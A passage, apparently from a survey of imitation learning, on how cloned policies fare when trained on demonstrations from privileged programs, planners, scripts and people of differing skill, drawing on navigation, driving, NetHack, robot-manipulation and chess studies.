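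Privileged information explains less of the 19-point difference between people and the frontier program, because the program had to find the target for itself. Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute this difference to how people search. A person looking for a microwave heads for the kitchen, whereas the program explores the same way whatever it is looking for. When they varied the frontier data from 10,000 to 150,000 demonstrations, success stopped improving at about 70,000, and they explain this the same way. They did not test the explanation directly.

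### Shortest paths in thousands of houses

*SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) is a counterexample to the case against shortest paths. It generated about 200,000 artificial houses and trained clones on shortest paths through them, without human demonstrations or reinforcement learning. Its object-search clone succeeded 57.0% of the time in new houses. The clone looked into rooms and turned back from dead ends, although no demonstration had shown either behavior.

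They tested several ingredients separately, some with a policy trained only to search and others with one trained on four household tasks:

| Version of SPOC | Success at object search |
|---|---|
| **Trained only to search** | 57.0% |
| With 100 houses instead of 10,000, and equally many episodes | 43.5% |
| With 1,000 episodes instead of 100,000 | 19.0% |
| With an exploring planner as supervisor | 46.5% |
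| **Trained on four tasks** | 55.0% |
| With a training window of 10 steps instead of 100 | 34.0% |
| With an older image network | 19.6% |
| With the true location of the target supplied | 85.0% |

Ehsani and colleagues suggest that *PIRLNav*'s shortest-path clone did poorly because its data came from only 120 scenes and so lacked variety. This can explain only part of the gap between the clone and SPOC, because SPOC trained on just 100 houses still succeeded 43.5% of the time, nearly seven times as often as the clone. The image network and the length of the training window had larger effects. The comparison is also inexact, because *PIRLNav* used scans of real buildings and a different robot. SPOC had no human demonstrations to compare against, so its results do not show that shortest paths are as good as human searches.

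The formula for the imitation gap suggests how a clone of shortest paths might learn to search. In the corridor, averaging the labels makes the clone choose at random because both directions look the same. In a house, one doorway may look as if it leads to a kitchen, and if most mugs are in kitchens, most of the labels point that way. Demonstrations that start in a room without a mug show how to leave it. Memory may also help. Every demonstration goes straight to its target, so a clone that remembers its moves will tend to continue in the direction it first guessed instead of switching back and forth. Ehsani and colleagues did not test this account, but it fits the large benefit they found from longer windows.

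Later projects have often kept the program but made it explore. *FOM-Nav* (2025) generates exploring routes automatically, on the grounds that shortest paths limit exploration and human searches are expensive. The program in *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) picks a branch at random at each junction and backtracks from dead ends, and produced two million training samples. *IntentNav* (2026) instead reuses human data, converting the keypresses from 23,767 of the *Habitat-Web* searches into choices of where to explore next. According to *Beyond Isolation* (2026), most navigation benchmarks still rely on shortest paths.

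In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a system on 3.1 million frontier-exploration demonstrations. It found six kinds of object in 83.0% of attempts in HM3D, the collection of scanned buildings that *PIRLNav* used. The best *PIRLNav* policy, which combined human demonstrations with reinforcement learning, had reached 70.4%. StopWatch uses much newer pretrained networks, so the comparison does not show that frontier exploration is the better supervisor. However, the result suggests that the plateau at 70,000 demonstrations was not a fixed limit of frontier data.

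Liu and colleagues also found that their clones had more trouble stopping than searching. When one clone looked for kinds of object it had not been trained to find, it came within 25 centimetres of the target in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. Success rose to 89% when the researchers told it which objects were in view and how far away the target was. The frontier program searches the same way for every object, so a clone can copy its search even when the object is new. To stop, though, the clone must recognise the target, and each demonstration contains only one example of stopping. SPOC's rise from 55% to 85% when it was given the target's location suggests the same weakness.

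### What would happen if the demonstrations were pooled

*Habitat-Web*, *PIRLNav* and *SPOC* all compared supervisors by training a separate clone on each. What follows about mixtures is an inference from the formulas.

In the game with four doors, suppose a person always enters the code and earns 1 point, while the program always opens the good door and earns 2. If each supplies half the games, the two supervisors average 1.5 points. An exact clone with access to the full state would match that average. A clone that cannot see which door is good enters the code half the time and opens a random door the other half, so it averages 0.17. A clone of the person alone would score 1, so adding the program's games lowers the clone's score by five sixths, even though the program scores twice as much as the person.

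A supervisor's own success rate is therefore a poor guide to its value in a mixture when it has privileged information. In *Habitat-Web*, keeping only the most successful and efficient demonstrations would have kept the shortest paths and discarded the human demonstrations.

The harm is smaller in the corridor. Suppose the person always tries the right-hand end first, and both supervisors label every position, as in DAgger. With equal shares, the clone steps right three quarters of the time until it sees an end, and it needs 28 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 19 for a clone of the person and 91 for a clone of the program. The program's labels split evenly between left and right, so the person's labels make the clone favor the right. If the person supplies only a tenth of the labels, the average is about 75 steps.

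In a real house, the effect of shortest-path labels should depend on whether the target, such as a bed, is in view. Before the robot sees the bed, the labels depend on a map it does not have. Once the bed is visible, a person and a shortest-path program would take much the same route, so pooling their labels from that point should do little harm and would add examples of the final approach.

### Making the program easier to copy

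Weihs and colleagues kept the program unchanged but changed how the clone learned from it. Their method, ADVISOR, trains a second output of the network purely by imitation. The policy learns mainly by imitation where this output reproduces the program's action well, and mainly by reinforcement learning elsewhere. In the door game, ADVISOR earned the full point, while all the alternatives averaged zero or less. In a simulated object search with a shortest-path supervisor, ADVISOR's policy succeeded 29.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for imitation alone. Reinforcement learning alone ended slightly higher, at 31.6%, but after a tenth of the training it had reached only 11.1%, while ADVISOR had reached 22.7%.

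Another approach is to restrict the information the program uses. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) did this by hand in *LEAD* for PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver for the CARLA simulator related to PDM-Closed. PDM-Lite is given the exact position and motion of every vehicle and pedestrian. It may brake for somebody the student's cameras cannot see, or pull out through a narrow gap because it has the other car's exact speed. A student that copies it in pulling out through such gaps, without knowing the exact speed, will sometimes crash.

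The revised expert, also called LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, and allows for darkness and bad weather when deciding what is visible. Speed-limit signs are only sometimes in view, so the expert drives no faster than nearby traffic even when the limit is higher. It brakes when a visible hazard is close, even if it hasn't yet predicted a collision. It also slows down at night and in heavy rain, and when turning across traffic it treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are.

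Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same student on equal amounts of data from each expert. The driving score is the fraction of the route completed, reduced for each infraction, on a scale of 0 to 100. On Longest6 v2, whose routes are about two kilometres long, the student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On the 150-metre routes of Bench2Drive, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9. The experts scored almost the same, with 73 each on the long routes and 97.0 and 96.8 on the short ones. The student therefore improved because one expert was better to learn from, not because that expert scored higher. Some of the improvement may be due to caution, since a student's copying errors are less dangerous when the expert leaves more room. The comparison changed both visibility and caution, so it cannot separate their effects.

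Changing the student can also narrow the gap. The expert had the whole route, but the student received only one point to aim for and tended to steer straight at it even when something was in the way. Changing how the network used this point raised the score on long routes to 40.7, and also supplying the previous and next points raised it to 42.1. With more data, better sensors and a larger image network, the student eventually reached 62.

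*LEAD* also partly mixes program and human data. For the NAVSIM benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues trained a camera-only student on human driving together with 100,000 simulated images from CARLA. They used the simulated images only to teach the network to recognise its surroundings, because they did not want to mix LEAD's driving style with that of the human drivers. The score on the navhard test still rose from 28.3 to 31.4. They left combining human and LEAD driving labels for future work.

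RAIL restricts the program automatically. It trains one network to encode the program's observations and another to encode the clone's, so that the two produce matching codes for the same moment. The program learns by reinforcement learning with only its code as input, and after training the clone's code replaces the program's. The program's rewards must not influence the encoders, or the codes would start to include privileged information that improves its score. RAIL works only if the program is a learned policy, so it cannot restrict a hand-written planner like PDM-Lite.

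### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon-exploration game drawn in text characters. Every dungeon is different, and a game can last tens of thousands of keypresses. The strongest program in a 2021 competition was AutoAscend, which contains no neural network. It works through a priority list of hand-written routines for tasks such as fighting, eating and exploring, and records information about the creatures and objects it encounters.

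*Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) released 109,545 games played by AutoAscend, with every keypress recorded, and about 1.5 million games played by people on a public server. The human recordings show the screen but not the keypresses.

| | AutoAscend | People |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 109,545 | 1,511,228 |
| Recorded steps | 3.5 billion | 9.9 billion |
| Median score | 5,422 | 836 |
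| Mean score | 10,105 | 127,218 |

The typical human game was much worse than the typical AutoAscend game, but the best were far better, and people won about 22,000 times.

A clone trained on AutoAscend's games scored 554, about a twentieth of the program's average. The human games were missing their keypresses, so Hambro and colleagues trained a network to infer each key from two successive screens. The network's training examples came from random play, which covers very little of the game. A clone trained on the human games with these inferred keys scored 5.4, which reflects the quality of the keys more than the value of people as supervisors. Reinforcement learning alone scored 868. Adding imitation of AutoAscend raised the score to 1,282, while adding imitation of people instead left it almost unchanged at 884.

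In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) suspected that the clones struggled partly because the recordings did not show which routine AutoAscend was following. They modified the program to log which of its 11 main strategies had produced each action, and collected another 109,907 games. Their clone first predicted the strategy, then chose the key using a part of the network dedicated to that strategy.

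This raised the mean score of a recurrent network from 658 to 931. Enlarging the network without the strategy labels did not help, so the gain seems to have come from the information in the labels. But in a stronger network that included a transformer, the labels lowered the score from 1,318 to 1,151. Piterbarg and colleagues think the labels help networks that underfit the data and hurt those that already overfit it. The best policy combined strategy labels with reinforcement learning and scored 1,551, while AutoAscend scored 8,556.

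Training on more games brought diminishing returns, and doubling the size of the transformer network made it perform worse. Each network trained for only 48 hours on one graphics processor, so these results do not rule out larger gains from longer training.

The imitation gap probably accounts for some of the shortfall. The recordings contain only the text screen, while the game can give programs more detailed information. The recordings also omit AutoAscend's notes about earlier events. But a clone with a good enough memory could reconstruct many of those notes from past screens, so much of the shortfall may come from the difficulty of learning such a long and varied game.

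Neither study pooled the two supervisors. If the human keypresses were available, people would supply 93% of the games in the pool but only 74% of the recorded steps, because so many human games end early. The first moves would come mostly from human games, most of which never got beyond what NetHack classes as beginner level, while the records from deep in the dungeon would come mostly from skilled players. An exact clone of the pool would therefore usually open like a beginner and often die before reaching the states where its supervisors were experts.

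## Robot manipulation: scripted, planned and human demonstrations

Unlike the NetHack studies, several robot manipulation projects have trained a single policy on both human and machine-made demonstrations. The human demonstrations usually come from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot's arms and grippers remotely. The machine-made ones can come from a script, a motion planner, a program that alters a recorded human motion, or a general-purpose AI model.

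### Scripts for the tasks people skipped

A scripted controller supplied most of the data in AutoRT, the system in which language models propose tasks for robots to try. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) reports 73,293 episodes from a script that could only pick things up, 3,060 from teleoperation and 936 from the learned policy RT-2. People supplied 4% of the episodes, but they succeeded much more often than the script, so keeping only successful episodes for training would have raised the human share to about 14%.

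To test the data, Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned RT-1, an earlier policy trained only on teleoperation, on equal parts of its original data and AutoRT's. They then tested it on two kinds of task that RT-1 had done badly. It picked objects from surfaces of different heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from 0, and wiped successfully in 3 of 10, up from 1. With only the teleoperated part of AutoRT's data, the results were 0 of 24 and 2 of 10.

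These samples are too small to settle anything, since two equally good policies would produce a split as lopsided as three successes to none about a quarter of the time. Still, the script's data could plausibly help with picking, because it supplied examples that the new human data mostly lacked. The script did nothing but pick, whereas AutoRT's instructions for proposing tasks to teleoperators ruled out simple picking and placing so that people would spend their time on harder motions.

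### A thousand variations on one human demonstration

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Real2Render2Real*, generated robot demonstrations from a single video of a person doing the task by hand. They scanned the objects with a phone, and a program tracked how the objects moved in the video. For each new starting position, the program adapted the recorded path so that it still ended at the goal, then worked out arm movements that would carry the object along it. It then rendered the images the robot's camera would have recorded. The program didn't simulate forces, so it never checked whether a grasp would hold. One graphics card produced 51 demonstrations a minute, compared with 1.7 for a teleoperator.

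Yu and colleagues tested clones on five tasks with a real two-armed robot, with 15 attempts per task. One clone was a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a sequence of actions. The other was π0-FAST, a large robot model that had already learned from other data. These are their average success rates over the five tasks:

| Training data | Diffusion policy | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| 150 human demonstrations | 65% | 69% |
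| 150 generated demonstrations | 39% | 15% |
| 1,000 generated demonstrations | 68% | 79% |

A generated demonstration was thus less useful than a human one, but the program could make enough of them to compensate. Varying the paths was essential. For the task of putting a mug on a coffee maker, the researchers also generated 1,000 demonstrations that all repeated the original object motion. With these, the diffusion policy's success rate fell from 53% to 7%, and π0-FAST's fell from 80% to zero.

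The mug task was the only one that combined human and generated data, with 150 human demonstrations and 1,000 generated ones. The diffusion policy succeeded on 6 of 15 attempts with human data alone, 8 with generated data alone and 13 with both. Under the same three conditions, π0-FAST succeeded on 11, 12 and 11.

The diffusion policy's gain over human data alone, from 6 to 13, is probably real, unless an unusually good or bad training run produced it. If two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in fifty. The gain over generated data alone, from 8 to 13, is less certain, because a gap at least that large would arise about one time in nine. If that gain is real, the amount of data probably doesn't explain it, since the human demonstrations made the generated set only 15% larger. They may have helped because they contained real camera images and real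 contact between gripper and mug.

Yu and colleagues suspect that π0-FAST did not improve because they trained it with LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added parameters and so limits how much the model can change. They did not test this explanation.

### When adding demonstrations makes a policy worse

*LocoManiLab* compared six training sets on 20 household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Sixteen of the tasks were short, such as closing a cabinet, and four chained several steps together. The data came from three sources:

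- **Teleoperation** by people wearing virtual-reality headsets.
- **Motion synthesis**, in which geometric rules set targets for the robot's hands and a route planner sets targets for its body. A learned model then generates whole-body motion towards those targets.
- **Augmentation**, in which a program replays one human demonstration per task with slightly different timing and starting positions.

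For both machine-made sources, the researchers kept only demonstrations that completed the task. They trained two large pretrained models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, on each set and tested each result 400 times:

| Training data | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 82.0% | 89.2% |
| Synthesis | 37.2% | 41.5% |
| Augmentation | 58.2% | 51.7% |
| Teleoperation and synthesis | 71.8% | 85.2% |
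| Teleoperation and augmentation | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| All three | 46.2% | 84.5% |

No mixture beat teleoperation alone for π0.5. GR00T's best mixture added two successes in 400 attempts, and GR00T succeeded less often with all three sources than with augmented data alone.

The averaging formula for exact clones does not explain such a fall. If the simulator always responds to the same action in the same way, an exact clone of a pool of successful demonstrations should always succeed. The loss must come from something the clone could not observe or did not learn accurately. In *LocoManiLab*'s main experiments, training updated all of π0.5 but left GR00T's image and language networks frozen. Freezing them may have made it harder for GR00T to fit several styles of movement. Yu and colleagues suspect that LoRA has a similar effect, but neither study tested the idea. The mixture shares also differed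 between pools because the researchers simply joined the datasets, and longer demonstrations supplied more training samples.

On the four multi-step tasks, adding augmented data raised GR00T's successes from 45 to 55 out of 80 but lowered π0.5's from 61 to 51, which shows how hard it is to generalise from one model to another. The researchers trained each model only once on each mixture, so some of these differences may come from randomness in training, which can have a large effect. In *The Latent That Never Was*, Kang (2026) repeatedly trained another robot policy on the same demonstrations with different random seeds. The standard deviation of its success rate ranged from less than one percentage point to almost 17, depending on the task and settings.

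### Replacing half of the human demonstrations

Generated demonstrations can also replace human ones. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm directly. For each task, they gave the model five human demonstrations and some short examples of correcting mistakes. They then trained π0.5 on 20 of the model's successful episodes per task, combined with 20 human demonstrations, and trained a second policy on 40 human demonstrations per task.

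| Task | 20 human and 20 generated | 40 human |
|---|---|---|
| Operate a claw machine | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stack cups | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Fold a cloth | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Close a lid | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| **Total** | **41 of 80** | **41 of 80** |

The totals are equal, but with 80 attempts each, the true success rates could still differ by up to about 15 percentage points in either direction. Kim and colleagues also note that they did not train a policy on the 20 human demonstrations alone. If that policy would also have succeeded about 41 times, the generated episodes did not improve the success rate.

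Other results don't clearly indicate how it would have done. Yu and colleagues' diffusion policy averaged 55% with 100 human demonstrations per task but only 25% with 50. In *LocoManiLab*, by contrast, GR00T using the testbed's main controller did almost as well on short tasks with 10 demonstrations per task as with 50.

GPT-6 Astra was also slow. Its episodes could take tens of minutes, and some took more than 100 minutes, so it lacked a scripted controller's usual speed advantage. But it needed less human labour, and its episodes included corrections after small errors, which may help a cloned policy that drifts.

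### Which policies gained

Among the studies that included a human-only control, machine-made demonstrations helped mainly when the policy did poorly without them. With human demonstrations alone, RT-1 scored 0% on picking and 10% on wiping, the diffusion policy scored 40%, and GR00T scored 56% on multi-step tasks. Policies that scored 73% or higher without machine-made demonstrations gained little or got worse when they were added. Low-scoring policies did not always improve either. GR00T fell from 56% to 44% on the multi-step tasks when the researchers added both kinds of machine-made data.

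This pattern makes sense if the extra demonstrations fill gaps in the human ones. A policy that already does well has fewer gaps to fill, but it still has to learn the machine's different way of moving. Chance could also produce this pattern, because a policy that scores badly after an unlucky training run will usually score better the next time, whatever data it receives. Repeating the training several times on each dataset would help distinguish these explanations.

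### Why planned motions can be hard to clone

A planner that solves a task reliably can still be a poor supervisor. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?* (2024), using two robot arms that had to turn a large cylinder 180 degrees. The arms could not turn it that far in one movement, so they had to let go and regrip it along the way.

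One planner used a *rapidly exploring random tree*, or RRT, a common way to search for a path:

1. It starts a tree of reachable positions, containing only the current one.
2. It picks a random position for the cylinder as a temporary target.
3. It finds the position in the tree nearest to that target, plans a short push towards the target, and adds the result to the tree. Sometimes it tries a new grip instead.
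4. It repeats this until a branch reaches the goal, then returns the path along that branch.

Random targets help the planner find a way around obstacles, but they also mean that two searches from nearly the same position can push the cylinder in different directions, and that some pushes move it away from the goal. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues wrote a greedy planner that always pushes towards the goal and changes its grip only when an arm reaches the limit of its movement.

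They measured inconsistency with *entropy*. If an event has B possible outcomes and outcome b occurs with frequency p<sub>b</sub>, its entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\log_B p_b$$

The entropy is 0 when the outcome is always the same and 1 when all outcomes are equally common. For example, if the robot changes its grip at a given stage in half of the demonstrations, the entropy is 1, and if it does so in 5% of them, the entropy is about 0.29. In the RRT demonstrations, the entropy of grip changes stayed close to 1 for most of the task, so a clone had little information about when to let go.

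The researchers trained the same kind of diffusion policy on each planner's demonstrations and tested it from 100 starting positions:

| Number of demonstrations | Clone of RRT | Clone of greedy planner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 99% |
| 500 | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 100% |

A diffusion policy can learn both a left push and a right push without averaging them, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that when actions vary this much, the data contains too few examples from each state to show how often each action occurs. The gap narrowed as the data grew, which fits this explanation. The RRT demonstrations covered slightly more states, but this did not make up for their inconsistency. The greedy planner's paths were also more direct, which may explain some of its advantage.

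Greedy planning is too simple for some tasks, such as turning a cube to any orientation in a robot hand. For this task, Zhu and colleagues used a planner with a fixed map of 24 standard orientations, a few ready-made rotations between them, and a fixed set of grips. Its demonstrations were more consistent than RRT's but covered fewer situations. When the cube landed in a position absent from the data, the clones often failed and could not recover.

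The training data for this task was also a mixture, although planners generated both parts. It contained 1,000 demonstrations of complete rotations and 5,000 of the final adjustment. A policy trained on all of them succeeded 74% of the time on an easier version of the task and 57% on a harder one. Training two separate policies and switching to the second for the final adjustment raised these rates to 82% and 68%.

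Zhu and colleagues did not add human demonstrations. If an engineer did, the planner's consistency would probably matter as well as its success rate, because plans found by random search would add many rare actions in states where people might behave fairly predictably.

### Does human variety need a special model?

Human demonstrations vary too, and a 2023 result with ACT (Action Chunking Transformers) suggested that a policy needed a special component to learn from them. ACT predicts 100 actions at a time. During training, an extra network called an encoder compresses the demonstrated actions into a *latent variable* z, a list of 32 numbers meant to record the style of the demonstration, so that the main network can learn several styles without mixing them up. When the robot acts on its own, there are no demonstrated actions to compress, so ACT sets z to zero.

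The original paper tested ACT on two simulated tasks, handing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. Each task had 50 human and 50 scripted demonstrations, with a separate policy trained on each set. Removing the latent-variable encoder cut average success with human data from 35.3% to 2%, but made almost no difference with scripted data. If this held generally, it would be a strong reason to include a latent variable when adding human demonstrations to scripted ones.

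There was also a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. ACT minimises the absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated actions, so its best single prediction is the median of the demonstrated actions. In the example of the parked car, when 70% of the records steer left, the median is 10 degrees left, whereas squared error gives four. But a two-armed robot has many joints, and ACT predicts each of them at 100 time steps. Kang notes that these medians can combine into a movement that nobody demonstrated.

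Kang repeated the encoder experiment in September 2026 using the original code. In an initial test on video-compressed images, policies trained on human data averaged 26.0% success with the encoder and 45.2% without it. Kang then trained ten pairs of policies on the original images, and the encoder raised success by an average of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −7.0 to 13.6). This interval is consistent with a modest effect in either direction, but not with the original drop of 33 points. Kang could not establish what caused that drop, but found that changing the training length or the rule for choosing which saved version to test could reverse which policy did better.

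The training loss helps to explain why the encoder made so little difference:

$$L=\text{mean absolute error}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The KL term measures how much information z carries about the demonstrated actions, and the original code sets its weight β to 10. Each unit of information, about 1.4 bits, therefore adds 10 to the loss, while the total error in the predicted actions was about 0.09. This strongly pushed training toward a z that carried almost no information, and Kang found that z did little to improve predictions on ACT's tasks.

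A difference between the two supervisors did remain. After 100,000 training steps with the original code, the success rates were as follows:

| Task and supervisor | With encoder | Without encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, human | 78.8% | 74.5% |
| Cube, scripted | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Peg, human | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| Peg, scripted | 50.4% | 48.8% |

With equal numbers of demonstrations, cloning the scripted controller worked better on both tasks. Its clones had less time for each attempt at inserting the peg. Kang did not pool the demonstrations, so the results do not show whether a mixture would do better than the scripted data alone, or whether a latent variable would help a policy learn from both kinds.

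### A person and a copilot in the same action

A program can also share each action with a person, as the force controller for a robot hand did. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, trained a *copilot*, a neural network that adjusts a teleoperator's commands. If the person's command is a<sup>h</sup> and the copilot's correction is a<sup>res</sup>, the robot receives

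$$a=a^h\oplus\alpha\,a^{\text{res}}$$

The symbol ⊕ means the correction shifts and rotates the commanded position of the robot's hand, and α limits the correction's size. The person still decides what to do and roughly where to move, while the copilot makes the small changes needed to line up the parts.

Sha and colleagues trained the copilot by reinforcement learning in simulation. Practising with a real person would have been too slow, so they replaced the person with a simple program built from less than five minutes of recorded teleoperation. The program finds recorded commands similar to the current one and replays a short stretch of what the person did next, with occasional random disturbances. Because it reuses real commands, it can imitate an operator's habits without a large dataset.

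Twelve beginners and four experienced operators then tried the copilot on a real robot, in tasks with less than a millimetre of clearance between parts. The beginners inserted pegs and fitted gears together, and the experienced operators threaded nuts onto bolts. The copilot helped the beginners succeed more often and the experienced operators work faster.

Copilot assistance also made the demonstrations more useful for cloning. A policy trained on assisted demonstrations completed 11 of 20 insertions, while one trained on unaided teleoperation completed 1 of 20. Two equally good policies would differ this much in only about 1 in 800 such tests, so luck in the test attempts probably doesn't explain the gap, but 20 attempts per policy are too few to measure its size precisely.

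Like the force-controller result, this comparison does not test pooling. But combining the supervisors within each action avoids one difficulty of pooling. If the recordings contain the commands the robot actually received, the clone doesn't have to choose which supervisor to copy.

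## Pooling people of differing skill: robot operators and chess players

Even without demonstrations from scripts or planners, most large robot datasets mix people of differing skill. Two studies of pooling people of differing skill had contrasting results. Policies trained on demonstrations from a mixed group of robot operators performed worse than predicted from the value of the demonstrations taken separately, whereas a network trained on the games of weak chess players reached a higher rating than any of them. Both studies trained single policies on actual mixtures, but all the supervisors were people, so any conclusion about hand-engineered controllers is an inference.

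### Six graded operators

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a set of manipulation tasks with demonstrations from operators of known skill. Six people steered a simulated robot arm remotely, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers classed two as better, two as okay and two as worse, according to experience. In the Square task, the robot fits a square nut over a rod. In the easier Can task, it moves a drinks can from one bin to another.

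They compared a policy that acts on the current observation alone with a recurrent network, which also remembers recent steps. These are the success rates on Square:

| Training data | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations, better operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 demonstrations, worse operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| All 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the worse operators' demonstrations hurt the policy without memory but helped the policy with memory. This fits the earlier inference that a pool of supervisors makes history useful. Memory also improved results on Square by about 25 percentage points with data from all six people, but by only about 5 with data from one skilled person. These figures average only three training runs, and they are probably a little high because they use each run's best result during training.

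The table can't show whether the worse demonstrations lost value in the pool, because the pool was also twice as large.

### What a demonstration is worth

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. They trained robomimic's recurrent network on sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations, varied the share that came from the worse operators, and repeated the training with up to 24 random seeds.

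Their measure is the *data multiple*, the ratio of the numbers of demonstrations two sets need to reach the same success rate. To estimate it, they plotted the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations and fitted parallel lines, one for each set. If one line lies a distance D to the right of another, its set needs e<sup>D</sup> times as many demonstrations.

On Square, with robomimic's limit of 25 seconds per attempt, a set of demonstrations from the worse operators alone must be 1.55 times as large as one from the better operators to match it (95% interval 1.39 to 1.73), or about 62 demonstrations to match 40.

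Most of that gap comes from slowness. The worse operators took 1.93 times as long on average, and 13 of their 100 demonstrations ran past the 25-second limit. They also had to grasp the nut again in about 20% of their demonstrations, compared with 2% for the better operators. Their clones were slow too. When Guo and colleagues gave the clones 100 seconds, the multiple fell to 1.11. With 100 demonstrations, success rose from 35% to 52% for the worse operators' clones, but only from 55% to 57% for the better operators' clones. The extra time helped less on Can, where the multiple fell from 1.88 to 1.61.

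### The extra cost of pooling

Suppose that each demonstration kept its value when it entered a mixed set. At 25 seconds, a worse demonstration is worth 1/1.55 of a better one, so a half-and-half set should have a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/1.55}=1.22$$

Guo and colleagues call this the *additive prediction*. The mixed set needed 13% more demonstrations than predicted (interval 6% to 21%). Matching 40 better demonstrations took about 55 mixed ones, compared with a prediction of about 49. The excess stayed between 13% and 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, even as the gap between the two groups nearly closed.

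At 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, clones of the mixed set succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for clones of the worse operators alone. Replacing half of the worse operators' demonstrations with better ones therefore lowered the success rate by between one and nine percentage points. This could not happen if demonstrations kept the same value when the groups were mixed, whatever weight each group had. With 24 demonstrations, the two sets did equally well.

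The extra weight that longer demonstrations get in training does not explain the excess. Robomimic's software picks short training sequences from anywhere in the data, so the slower operators supplied half of the demonstrations but 66% of the training sequences. Guo and colleagues retrained everything with a sampler that picks a demonstration first and then a place within it, which gives both groups equal weight. The excess was 14% with this sampler and 15% with the original one on the same 12 seeds.

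The evidence outside this setting is weaker. On Can, the excess was 9%, with an interval of 1% to 17%. For a diffusion policy on Square, it was about 11%, with an interval of −9% to 35%. The Square experiment was too small to show whether diffusion policies avoid the excess. It used only eight seeds and two dataset sizes, and the recurrent network's interval also included zero.

Differences in skill may not be the main cause. At 40 demonstrations, a set split between the two better operators needed about 40% more demonstrations than their separate values predicted (interval 17% to 68%). The headline figure of 13% excludes this effect because each group it compares already pools two people. Sets split between one better and one worse operator needed between 15% fewer and 30% more demonstrations than the additive prediction. This range is wide partly because one of the worse operators was a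 much poorer supervisor than the other.

Worse demonstrations can still be useful. When Guo and colleagues added an equal number of them to a set of better demonstrations, success rose at every size they tested. Adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones raised success about as much as adding 18 better ones. But the worse operators also take longer to record each demonstration, so hiring them for this is cheaper than hiring better operators only if they earn less than about a quarter of the better operators' hourly rate.

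### Why two good motions can interfere

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, distinguish two ways operators differ. Operators may take different paths, such as approaching an object from the left or the right, or they may follow the same path at different speeds. Shi and colleagues regard the different paths as real strategies that a policy should learn, and the different speeds as noise. If a policy predicts half a second of movement, the same camera image is paired with a longer movement from a fast operator than from a slow one.

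They trained a model to estimate the speed of each stretch of a demonstration and used it to remove the differences in speed while keeping the differences in path. Performance rose by 15%, as much as they would have expected from 2.5 times the pretraining data.

Guo and colleagues consider their excess consistent with this account but did not test it. Speed could also help explain why the two better operators interfered with each other, since a clone of one typically finished in 7.6 seconds and a clone of the other in 11.2.

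Paths can cause trouble as well. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, had a motion planner approach an object by way of a point on a circle above it. By changing the circle's radius and the number of directions the planner could use, they varied the shapes of the demonstrated paths without changing the task. They then measured the variety of those shapes, ignoring speed and the object's location, as

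$$H_G=\ln d_{\text{eff}}+\ln\sum_j\lambda_j$$

where each λ<sub>j</sub> is the variance along one independent way in which the paths differ, and d<sub>eff</sub> is the effective number of such ways. On a cube-stacking task, the widest detours raised H<sub>G</sub> from 2.90 to 3.67 when the direction was random, but only to 3.00 when every detour went the same way.

Success tended to rise and then fall as H<sub>G</sub> increased. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to better state coverage and the fall to ambiguity about which strategy the policy should follow. The best level of variety was lower when the task was easier or the data more plentiful, and for π0.5, the large pretrained model, more variety only reduced success. This complicates the advice to keep every path and discard only the differences in speed. It also resembles the results in manipulation, where machine-made demonstrations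 mostly helped policies that did badly without them.

### A chess network that outplayed its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next character in text records of human chess games from the website Lichess. Each network's training data included only players rated below a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received no ratings, no picture of the board and no rules.

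When they chose their moves in the right way, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect about 95% of the points under the usual rating formula. The network with a cap of 1500 showed no such gain. Each network's rating comes from 300 games against Stockfish, whose strength the researchers had calibrated against other programs. The ratings may therefore not exactly match those the networks would earn against people.

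The right way to choose was *low-temperature sampling*. A network gives each possible move a probability p(a). Sampling at temperature τ replaces it with

$$p_\tau(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. As the temperature approaches zero, the network plays its most likely move almost every time.

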